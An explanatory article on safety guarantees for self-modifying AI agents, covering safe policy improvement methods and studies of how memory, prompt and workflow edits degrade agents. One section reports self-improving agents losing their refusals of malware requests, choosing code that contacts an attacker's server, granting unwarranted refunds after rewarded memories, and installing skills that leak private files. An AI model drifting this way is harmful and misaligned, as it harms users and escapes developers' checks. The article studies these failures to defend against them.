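# Guaranteeing that an adaptive AI system does no worse than leaving it unchanged

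## What "no worse than doing nothing" means

An adaptive system is a program or machine that changes its own behaviour in response to results. Examples include a spam filter that learns from the messages its user flags and software that adjusts an insulin dose to a patient's record. The changes are meant to improve the system, but they can make it worse than it would have been without learning, for instance when a new rule is based on too little data or on one lucky week. Researchers in statistics, reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards) and, more recently, language-model engineering have looked for methods with a guarantee, usually a probabilistic one, that the adapted system performs at least as well as some reference point.

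### Adapting without retraining

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining after every session costs too much, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to weaken the model's general abilities, as Chen, Huang and colleagues note in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026). Many developers of agents (language models set up to act over many steps, often by calling tools) therefore leave the weights alone and let the harness change instead. The harness is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. A lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness is called a self-edit.

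A small edit to an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a loop in which the agent reads relevant records, acts, and then writes, merges or deletes records. A customer-support agent that has handled hundreds of returns might condense them into one rule: customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. That rule can then influence how the agent handles every similar request. If the rule is wrong, the agent retrieves the same error each time, and Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the memory store for many steps.

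### A support agent that solves 60% of its tasks

A support agent for an online shop, for example, follows a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, that maps each situation (the conversation so far, the order, the shop's terms) to an action such as a reply or a refund. The model and harness together make up the policy, so editing one line of the prompt produces a new policy. A reward scores the outcome, here 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it does not. The expected return J is the average total reward a policy earns over the tasks it will meet and the randomness in its replies. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks has J = 0.60.

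Nobody observes J directly, so it has to be estimated from tests. Suppose the agent proposes a self-edit, and the edited version, the candidate, solves 252 of 400 test tasks, or 63%. A 95% lower confidence bound is a figure calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, it is above the true value at most 5% of the time. Here it is about 59%. Even if the old version's success rate is known to be exactly 60%, the test has not ruled out that the candidate is worse. At the same 63% success rate, the bound would reach 60% with about 700 tasks. If the old version also needs a fresh test, each version needs roughly 1,400.

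Real trials have the same difficulty. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) gave a small open model notes that a larger model had written from the small model's mistakes, then tested it on 114 retail customer-service tasks, four times each. The standard harness solved 82.9% and the version with learned notes solved 81.6%, a difference of −1.3 points with a 95% interval from −5.9 to +3.3. The notes did change the agent's behavior, since the number of conversations in which it changed items before changing the address fell from six to none. But the trial can't guarantee that the notes do no harm, because its data are consistent with a loss of nearly six points as well as a gain of three.

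### Three things "doing nothing" can mean

The adaptive agent is compared with a frozen version of itself that never began to adapt. Chen and colleagues use this comparison and call the frozen version the seed harness. "Baseline", without qualification, means this frozen version. It can differ from the incumbent, the version in use now, which may already contain accepted edits. If those edits made the incumbent worse, a new edit can improve on it and still leave the agent below its baseline.

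**The reference can be the human or older procedure that the system replaced**, as is usual in older work on decision-making. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses the strategy that a company, hospital or investor currently follows. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) gives a doctor's initial prescription as a possible reference. If the shop's human staff used to solve 85% of tasks, an agent that improves from 60% to 65% does better than its unchanged version but is still 20 percentage points worse than the staff.

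**No action in the world.** Here, doing nothing means leaving the request unanswered. Success rates can't show whether an agent does better than that, because they count a wrong refund and an untouched ticket equally as failures. Suppose a solved task scores 1, an untouched ticket 0 and a wrong refund −10. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and issues wrong refunds on 5% averages 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 per task. If a self-edit raises those figures to 66% and 7%, the average falls to 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04. The agent now solves more tasks, but the shop would do better to leave every ticket untouched.

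Even inaction needs a definition. In research on side effects, the unwanted disruptions an agent causes while doing its job, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three reference states of the world:

- The starting state is the world as the agent found it. Penalising any departure from it gives the agent a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, since nobody can undo the eating.
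- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing throughout. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt then has a reason to put it back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
- The stepwise inaction baseline supposes that the agent skipped only its latest action. This removes both incentives, provided the comparison also counts delayed effects.

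### What a guarantee has to fix

Most guarantees against getting worse are variants of one statement:

Pr[ J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated loss and δ is the failure probability. Anyone making such a guarantee must specify both, along with the quantity J, the baseline, when the inequality holds, and the feedback used as evidence.

The quantity is often an average, which can rise even when the system starts failing tasks it used to solve. Suppose the support agent solves 60% of its tasks, and a self-edit repairs a quarter of those it fails but breaks 15% of those it solves. The gain of 10 points and loss of 9 raise success to 61%, but nine in every hundred customers no longer get help they would have got before. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis around this split between failed and previously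 successful tasks, though its final guarantee is for the average. The user can also protect something other than the main objective. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) tested a method for adjusting insulin doses in which the protected quantity was the prevalence of low blood sugar.

It is natural to ask for a tolerated loss of zero, but verifying it takes many tests, because the number needed to rule out a loss grows with the inverse square of its size. Mitra and Saluja accepted a margin of one point when they screened single lessons.

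In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user picks a performance floor and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm may return a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Because any particular policy is either below the floor or not, δ describes the procedure, limiting how often it errs across the data sets it might have received. The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether δ covers a single decision or the system's whole life.

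Feedback may come from logs of past behaviour, fresh tests, or only the outcome of the system's latest action, which doesn't show how the alternatives would have performed. It may also be wrong. When Mitra and Saluja had a tool-use benchmark audited, reviewers judged 146 of 240 test items defective, mostly because the scorer marked correct responses as failures.

Published guarantees differ on nearly all of these terms. The table compares four, including one from *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) for bandits, which are programs that learn by trying options one at a time. All four hold with high probability, not with certainty.

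| Source | Quantity | Reference | When it holds | Tolerated loss | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues (2015) | Expected return | A floor the user sets | Each time the method returns a policy | None below the floor | Logs of earlier policies |
| Wu and colleagues | Total expected reward so far | A default action | Every round | A set fraction | Reward of the chosen action only |
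| Chandak and colleagues | Expected return | The existing policy | One future episode | None | Logs from a smoothly changing world |
| Cai and colleagues | Average reward over user tasks | The incumbent | Each adopted edit | None | Tests on sampled user tasks |

### Ending above the baseline after weeks below it

Whether a guarantee protects anyone can depend on when it applies. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 tasks a week and would solve 600 of them if left unchanged. A bad self-edit drops it to 450 a week for four weeks. In the fifth week it finds a better rule, and it solves 650 a week from then on.

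| End of week | Solved so far | Frozen agent's total | 90% of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 600 | 540 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| 8 | 4,400 | 4,800 | 4,320 |
| 10 | 5,700 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| 16 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 8,640 |

An evaluator who tests the agent in week 10 finds it five points above its baseline. By then it has left 300 more customers without a solution than the frozen agent would have, and it makes up this shortfall only at the end of week 16. The last column applies the rule from Wu and colleagues' example of a company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The agent breaks that rule in the first week and stays in breach until week 8. Someone who checks the same 10% allowance only at week 10 finds no breach.

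Chen and colleagues measured a milder case. One agent learned to answer questions about three databases in turn, storing lessons in a memory it could search. On the third database, which holds medical records on thrombosis, it finished 1.5 points above its seed harness. But its average on that database over the three checkpoints was 0.7 points below the seed harness, and at the second checkpoint, before it had trained on that database, it was 3.5 points below. If anyone relied on the agent before the final checkpoint, these earlier losses matter as well as the final gain.

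### Measuring the baseline at the same time

Suppose the support agent's 60% was measured in October, and the adapted version scores 66% in December. December's customers mostly ask where their parcels are, which is easy, and the frozen agent would have solved 70% of their requests. Adapting has therefore lowered the score by four points, but a manager who compares 66% with October's 60% would see a six-point gain. The manager could also make the opposite mistake. If a new returns policy makes the work harder, the frozen agent might fall to 50% while the adapted one scores 55%, and a manager who compares that with October's 60% would undo a useful change.

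Chandak and colleagues therefore define both sides of the inequality for the same future episode. Neither policy's future performance is known in advance, so their method forecasts both from past trends. It adopts the new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the upper bound on the old policy's; otherwise it runs the old policy again. Past data can't support such a forecast if the world can change arbitrarily, so they assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend and that the system's own actions do not drive the change. An abrupt change, such as a shop replacing its ordering software overnight, violates the smoothness assumption.

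The owner of a fixed-weight agent can compare it with an unchanged version more directly, by keeping a frozen copy of the harness running, since the harness is only text and code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for trading tasks in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. They give a non-evolving agent the same stream of tasks as the evolving one and test both on matched episodes at each checkpoint. A live service could do the same by routing a random share of customers to the frozen copy, though those customers would miss any real improvement. Old benchmark scores are a poor substitute because benchmarks can change. For example, scores from the October 2026 release of the customer-service benchmark that Mitra and Saluja used are not comparable with those from earlier versions.

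Holding conditions equal also wastes less evidence. A common test compares the most pessimistic estimate of the new policy with the most optimistic estimate of the old one. If uncertainty about the customers means the frozen agent could score anywhere from 55% to 65%, an exact copy of it fails this test, because the copy's 55% is compared with the original's 65%. Petrik and colleagues instead find the worst-case difference between the two policies, using the same assumptions about the world for both. An exact copy then shows a difference of zero and passes.

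### Refusing every change

A weakness of every guarantee of this form is that an exact copy passes. A support agent that rejects all self-edits stays at 60% of the October tasks, or at whatever the frozen agent would score in December. With probability 1, it never falls below its baseline, and it needs no feedback. The algorithm of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh correctly returns "No Solution Found" when there is too little evidence, but a method that returned this every time would always meet the same guarantee.

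So a method also needs a second score for how often it adopts an improvement. The 2019 insulin study reports both scores. Over 200 simulated trials, the constrained method never adopted a dosing policy that raised the prevalence of low blood sugar, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A conventional learner often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

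An adaptive agent can also reject many edits and still do worse than if it had been left unchanged. One agent in Chen and colleagues' study had an acceptance gate, a rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. On the three-database stream, the gate rejected at least half of the proposed edits, but the agent still finished 1.5 points below its seed harness.

Theorists have tried to state the two demands together. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers an endless series of proposed changes and requires that the chances of accepting a harmful change add up to a finite number, while the chances of accepting a good one add up to infinity. A gate that accepts nothing meets the first condition but fails the second. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, for agents modelled as arbitrary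 programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can both reject every non-improvement and never miss an available improvement. That result covers the fully general case, so a gate for a narrow task may do much better.

A flat record also doesn't always mean that the gate is too strict. Cai and colleagues point out that validation can adopt a qualifying edit only if the agent has proposed one. If each proposal has a one-in-twenty chance of qualifying, a batch of twenty independent proposals has about a 64% chance of containing at least one that qualifies. In the remaining batches, even a perfect gate would leave the support agent unchanged.

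## How self-modifying agents fall below their unmodified versions

An agent that edits itself can perform worse than its unmodified version if it stores a wrong lesson in memory, changes its prompt or workflow in ways that help on some tasks but hurt on others, or reuses a flawed tool. Since 2025, several groups have looked for such losses, mostly by running the same agent with and without the ability to learn.

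### Wrong lessons in memory

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, read a sample of the memories that a web-browsing agent had written for itself. One came from a task about whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site failed to show a route, so the agent took the two locations' coordinates from the web address, calculated the straight-line distance (about 21.7 km) and multiplied it by 1.3 to estimate the road distance. It correctly answered yes and received full reward. The reward only showed that the answer was right, but the agent also saved the method as a general fallback for map tasks. The earlier in a run it saved this workaround, the more often it retrieved it later, although the benchmark's intended method was to use the site's own route planner.

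Failed tasks can also produce bad lessons. In one shopping task, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked to see something that could help. The correct answer was the shop's page for a mouth guard, but the agent gave general medical advice. It then saved a note about gathering a patient's details before offering medical guidance, which doesn't help with shopping. In another task, the agent correctly reported spending of $0.00, but the scorer accepted only "0", so the agent saved advice to look for missing purchases under other accounts.

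Some of the lessons the agent saved would have been sensible in a different environment. It kept saving advice to use APIs, which are interfaces for programs, although it could only work through a browser. It also saved advice to ask the user for confirmation, but the test environment had no user to reply, so an agent following that advice could wait until its time ran out.

### The same agent with and without memory

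Ye and colleagues then measured how two published memory methods affected overall success. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful runs into short step-by-step workflows and shows the model all of them at every later task. ReasoningBank extracts up to three general insights from each run, successful or not, and retrieves only the most relevant ones.

The agent ran on GPT-5-mini and worked through three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks on sites such as shops, forums and maps), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Each setting had three runs. The memory-writing step received the true result of every task, which is better feedback than the judgement of another model that earlier work had relied on.

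In the benchmarks' usual task order, memory made little difference. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the average on all three benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and ReasoningBank raised it by 0.7 to 1.5. The largest gain, on WebArena, could easily be chance, since a difference at least that large would turn up about 23% of the time if memory had no effect.

Random task orders had a much larger effect on WebArena. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

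| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

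The no-memory agent handles each task separately, so its score does not depend on task order. The usual order helps a learning agent because easy tasks tend to come first. In two of the three task streams that Ye and colleagues plotted, the no-memory agent solved about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. An agent that learns in this order can fill its memory with lessons from tasks it can solve before it reaches the hard ones, but it cannot count on this order with real customers, who do not sort their requests by difficulty.

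Memory also made the results less predictable. The three benchmarks have 12 groups of tasks, divided by website or job role, so testing two methods gives 24 comparisons. In 17 of them, the standard deviation across runs was higher with memory, and in 11 it was more than 50% higher. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank increased the gap between the best and worst of three runs from 4.4 points to 7.8. Luck on the early tasks affects what the agent stores, which affects how it handles later ones. Someone who deploys such an agent gets a single run, which may be much worse than the average. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the increase was less consistent when Ye and colleagues tried other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

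Ye and colleagues suspected that many bad lessons came from missing information, so they gave ReasoningBank's memory-writing step the scoring criteria for each task and any error messages from the browser. They also told it to avoid advice about APIs or user confirmation. Success rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They report that this recovered 31% of the degradation under shuffled orders, though the figure is about 44% when measured against the no-memory agent's score. The agent with memory still did worse than the one without. A shop would also struggle to provide the same information, since it rarely has written scoring criteria for each customer's request.

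### A bad rule can come back after deletion

Suppose the support agent from the previous section stores a rule that customers who mention a delay should get a refund. It follows the rule in 40 conversations and keeps a record of each. The owner notices the rule and deletes it. The records still show refunds followed by satisfied customers, so when the agent next summarises its experience, it may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. To remove contaminated memory, the owner may therefore have to deal with the records and any later rules drawn from them, as well as the original rule.

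The evidence for the cycle itself is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent succeeded less often when it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they were drawn from records made while a flagged rule was in use. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both old and new rules look harmful. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

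In their main experiment, three open models learned from 500 practice attempts on each of three benchmarks: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school-science experiments (ScienceWorld). The researchers then froze the agents' memory and tested them on new tasks. The worst result came from ExpeL, a method that extracts rules from past attempts. Llama-4-Scout solved 7.2% of the household tasks with ExpeL, compared with 29.3% without memory.

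On the same tasks, however, ExpeL raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next from 70.4% to 88.0% and that of Gemma-4-31B from 72.7% to 96.7%. The experiment tested six existing memory designs, each with three models on three benchmarks. Only five of the 54 average scores were below the plain agent's.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores what the agent did and whether it worked, but no rules. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It either uses them as they are or writes temporary guidance from them: actions to imitate, an overall plan, or mistakes to avoid. It chooses whichever of these options has worked best on similar tasks and discards any guidance afterwards. This agent solved an average of 59.9% of tasks across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 53.5% for one that reused stored records directly and 49.0% for one that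 stored only inferred rules.

A more direct test compared discarding the guidance with keeping it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points. The largest difference was with Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the agent that kept its guidance solved 26.7%, slightly less than the plain agent.

Anti-Persistence beat the plain agent in all nine combinations, but its design doesn't guarantee this. The design ensures only that no inferred rule stays in storage, and errors can still pass from one task to the next through the records. It also discards good rules. In a small test on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent solved 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with faulty ones. Compared with having no stored skills, that is about five more tasks solved with correct skills and about one fewer with faulty ones.

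### Edits that help some tasks and hurt others

When an agent retrieves memories by similarity, a bad memory mostly affects tasks that resemble its source, whereas a line in the main prompt is present for every task. Suppose the support agent often fails at returns, so it adds an instruction to ask for the order number before doing anything else. Of its 1,000 weekly tasks, 200 are returns, and its success rate on them rises from 50% to 65%, a gain of 30 solved tasks. Its success rate on the other 800 falls from 62.5% to 57.5%, a loss of 40, because some customers who only have a question about delivery times give up when asked for an order number. The agent now solves 590 tasks a week instead of 600, but a developer who tested the edit only on returns would have seen a 15-point improvement.

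There is less direct evidence on prompt edits than on memory. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues tested an agent that could rewrite its standing instructions and add files of skills and reference notes. On a benchmark of office software tasks, the agent improved in some areas and got worse in others, and its overall success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with one model and from 30.5% to 29.7% with another. Both drops are small, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the prompt edits from that of the added files.

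ReasoningBank shows the same pattern on WebArena with the tasks in their usual order. It gained 1.5 points on average, but fell from 53.2% to 48.6% on map tasks while rising from 45.8% to 52.8% on shopping tasks.

### Better at the task, worse at refusing harmful requests

An edit can also make an agent behave worse on requests that the developer's tests leave out. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. The study compared agents before and after self-improvement on ordinary tasks and on safety tests. The refusal column shows how often each agent refused to write malicious software.

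| What changed | Ordinary task | Success before → after | Refusals before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a 7-billion-parameter coding model) | Mathematics problems | 54.0% → 72.6% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 50 software repairs | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Short coding problems | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% |

The model in the first row retrained itself on coding problems it had invented and solved. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in this training data, so the loss did not come from harmful examples. A further round of safety training recovered about 72% of what a related model had lost on another safety test.

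**Memory.** The agent in the second row spent three rounds distilling strategies from software repairs. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer malicious requests, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The prompt also told the agent to use the strategies to complete its current task, which may explain part of the change. When the researchers told it to treat memories as references only, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, and it still solved 60% of the repair tasks.

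A search program looked for the workflow, or arrangement of model calls, that solved the most coding problems. The winning workflow wrote three separate answers and combined them or picked the best. On ordinary problems this favours complete, detailed code. When the request is for malware, the most complete answer can be the most dangerous. In one case the workflow selected code that communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless version that only printed messages.

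Shao and colleagues also tested agents with memories in which the wrong behaviour had been rewarded. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of past interactions. In the customer-service history, refunds had led to high satisfaction 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy had done so only 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, the agent issued a full refund.

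Averaged over the models tested, such memories led to inappropriate decisions in 71.8% of cases, compared with none without the memories. Models differed widely. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro made inappropriate decisions in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that removing the misleading memory substantially reduced unsafe answers. The researchers constructed the memories in both studies, so these results show how agents respond to a misleading history but not how often they would build one themselves.

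In a separate simulation, Shao and colleagues let a customer-service agent accumulate its own memory over 100 interactions. Its behaviour was stable until, some time between the 50th and 60th interactions, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the 60th it had begun to favour refunds generally, and its safety score collapsed. The simulation covered only one service and one model, but it suggests that a long record of good behaviour may not give much warning of such a change.

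### Tools reused outside their original task

One of Shao and colleagues' agents wrote a tool to remove personal details from a customer database. The tool deleted names and phone numbers, as the user had asked. The agent later reused it on medical records, which needed more protection. The tool worked as before and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

A more systematic test used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second looked similar but carried a risk, such as an archive built to write files outside its own folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% because the tool was vulnerable and 31% because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test did not include an agent that writes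 fresh code each time, so it does not show whether reusing tools makes an agent less safe than its baseline.

Agents can also pick up flaws from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular public software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. Prompting it to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69%.

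*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares unmodified agents with agents that learn by saving skills, which are written procedures for later use. In one example, a user asks for a script that runs whenever programmers save their work and sends private configuration files to an outside address. The agent saves this as the standard procedure. In a later session, someone asks for the usual scripts on a new computer, and the agent installs one that leaks the files. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

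Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Success on harmless tasks during learning rose in 15 of the 21, so the usual score would often have improved. But half of the learning tasks were malicious by design and all the agents ran on the same model, so the figures are closer to stress-test results than to estimates for ordinary use.

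### How often agents end up worse

The two large studies of task success differ widely in how often agents with memory did worse than the no-memory agent. In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, 9 of the 14 combinations of method, benchmark and task order had a lower average, though some of these differences were within the noise. In Wang and colleagues' study, 5 of 54 did.

Part of the difference may come from when each study measures performance. Ye and colleagues score every task while the agent is still learning, so early mistakes count. Wang and colleagues score the agent only after ten rounds of practice, on new tasks of the same kinds. Their benchmarks are also narrower. ALFWorld has only six types of household task, so a lesson from one is likely to apply to many others, while WebArena's tasks range from editing code repositories to planning routes.

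It is hard to say whether stronger models would avoid these losses. ExpeL's collapse happened with the weakest of Wang and colleagues' three models. But a stronger starting point also leaves less to gain. ReasoningBank's developers had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of WebArena, while Ye and colleagues' agent solved 55.3% of the same subset without memory. Ye and colleagues also repeated the first shuffled order with two other models, and both ended below their no-memory scores, with GPT-OSS-120B falling from 40.6% to 37.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 49.0% to 48.0%. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

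None of these studies followed an agent in real use. The longest learning runs covered several hundred tasks, but a support agent could handle that many in a few days and continue for months. The benchmarks also gave a clear score after each task, whereas a real customer may leave no feedback or give a high rating for a mistaken refund.

Most of these agents also stored new lessons without first testing whether they helped. The workflow search was an exception, because it ran each candidate on coding problems and kept the best. But these tests measured only coding, so the resulting agent still refused just 5.6% of malicious requests.

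## Improving a policy from logged data: safe policy improvement

Most of the agents in the previous section adopted new lessons without testing them first. Live tests are also risky, because a bad candidate affects customers while the test runs. But any system that has been in use for a while has records of what it did and how each case turned out. In safe policy improvement, a learner must produce a new policy from these records alone. As in the first section, the new policy must be no more than a tolerated loss ζ worse than the old one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

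The old policy usually produced the logged data and also serves as the baseline. The log shows what happened after the actions this policy took, but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

### Reweighting the old agent's results

Suppose a shop's support agent offers a refund for 20% of damaged parcels and a replacement for the other 80%. A refund solves the problem 80% of the time and a replacement 55% of the time, so the agent solves 60% of cases overall. A candidate policy would offer refunds 60% of the time. The shop has a log of 1,000 cases, in which 160 of 200 refunds and 440 of 800 replacements solved the problem.

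The candidate is three times as likely as the old agent to offer a refund and half as likely to offer a replacement. Counting each refund case three times and each replacement case as half a case gives (3 × 160 + 0.5 × 440) / 1,000 = 0.70, which is the success rate the candidate would have. This calculation doesn't require running the candidate.

The multipliers 3 and 0.5 are likelihood ratios, and statisticians call the method importance sampling. If a conversation contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

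w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and T is the number of decisions. The method needs no model of how customers respond, because the probability of a customer's response to a given message is the same under both policies and cancels out.

The weighted average is correct on average for conversations of any length, provided the old policy has some chance of taking each action the new one might take, but its random error grows quickly as conversations get longer. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, measures this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate.

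In the parcel example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 500 unweighted cases. With ten such decisions per conversation, the average squared weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 1,000 conversations give about as much information as one unweighted conversation. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but also biases it.

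### Returning "No Solution Found"

High-confidence policy improvement, the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, uses the weighted results to compute a lower confidence bound on a candidate policy's expected return. If the bound is below the minimum the user set, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to search for a promising candidate and the rest to test it. If it tested two candidates on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passed could reach 10%, and a real search covers far more than two. Because only one candidate reaches the test, even a rough search can't raise that chance above 5%.

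When data are scarce, the search can also be limited to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. This limit makes the search less likely to pick a policy that looks good only by luck.

How much data the test needs depends on what the user is willing to assume. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound:

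- A concentration inequality, which holds for any distribution of the weighted returns. On the mountain car problem, where a simulated car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, it allowed an improvement after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with the restricted search.
- Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normal. It needed less data than the inequality.
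- A bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the data. It allowed improvements after as few as 50 attempts, but its error rate can exceed δ for some distributions.

In a separate simulation with heavy-tailed data, the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, although the allowed error rate was 5%. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. The inequality needs more data because its guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

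The floor is a fixed number, which Thomas and colleagues set to an estimate of the old policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a new policy can exceed the floor and still be worse than the old one.

The algorithm also can't learn the value of actions missing from the log. If the old agent never offered store credit, the log has no results for it, and the method in effect scores those cases as zero. This makes the estimate too low, so the guarantee still holds, but the algorithm can't discover that store credit works. A longer log from the same agent wouldn't help, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out for a related estimator.

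The guarantee also covers only one round of improvement. The 2015 paper said that over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one policy below the floor was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. A shop that updates its agent weekly with δ = 5% therefore has no guarantee after 20 weeks, when the bound reaches 100%. To keep the bound at 5% over those 20 updates, it could set δ to 0.25% for each.

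The observed error rates were much lower than the bound. Thomas and colleagues ran a repeated version on a small grid, on mountain car and on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. It made no errors on the grid or the advertising problem, and its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%. But that version reused test data between rounds, so its formal guarantee covered only the first change of policy.

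### Optimising against every plausible environment

Petrik and colleagues use the log to build a model of the environment. They treat the task as a Markov decision process, in which the system is always in one of a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The log gives an estimate of these probabilities and a limit on how wrong each estimate is likely to be. Every environment within those limits counts as plausible. The method then looks for the policy π with the largest guaranteed gain:

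maximise over π: the minimum over plausible environments M of [ J(π, M) − J(old, M) ]

Keeping the old policy always gives a gain of zero, so the best guaranteed gain can't be negative. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one if the true environment is among the plausible ones, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In this ideal form, the tolerated loss ζ is zero.

The method can change the policy in some states and leave it alone in others, whereas the 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the old policy makes a known mistake in one state and then reaches another state where the outcome is very uncertain. The old policy's return is either 10 or −10, depending on the environment. Correcting the mistake raises these returns to 11 and −9. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's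 best case rejects the correction because −9 is less than 10, even though the correction gains 1 in either environment.

Sometimes the best policy is randomized. Suppose one change gains 1 point in the first of two plausible environments and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither guarantees a gain by itself, but choosing between them with a coin toss gains half a point on average in each environment.

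The main drawback is the computation required. Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their practical version assumes that the effects of the old policy's own actions are known exactly from the log. In a simulated grid of customer interactions, this version improved on the old policy even when data were scarce. Optimising the estimated model with no allowance for error could produce a policy much worse than the old one.

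The shortcut weakens the guarantee because the old policy may have taken some of its actions only once or twice. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that if the old policy takes every action at least occasionally, the shortcut assumes there is no uncertainty at all. The method then becomes ordinary learning from a log.

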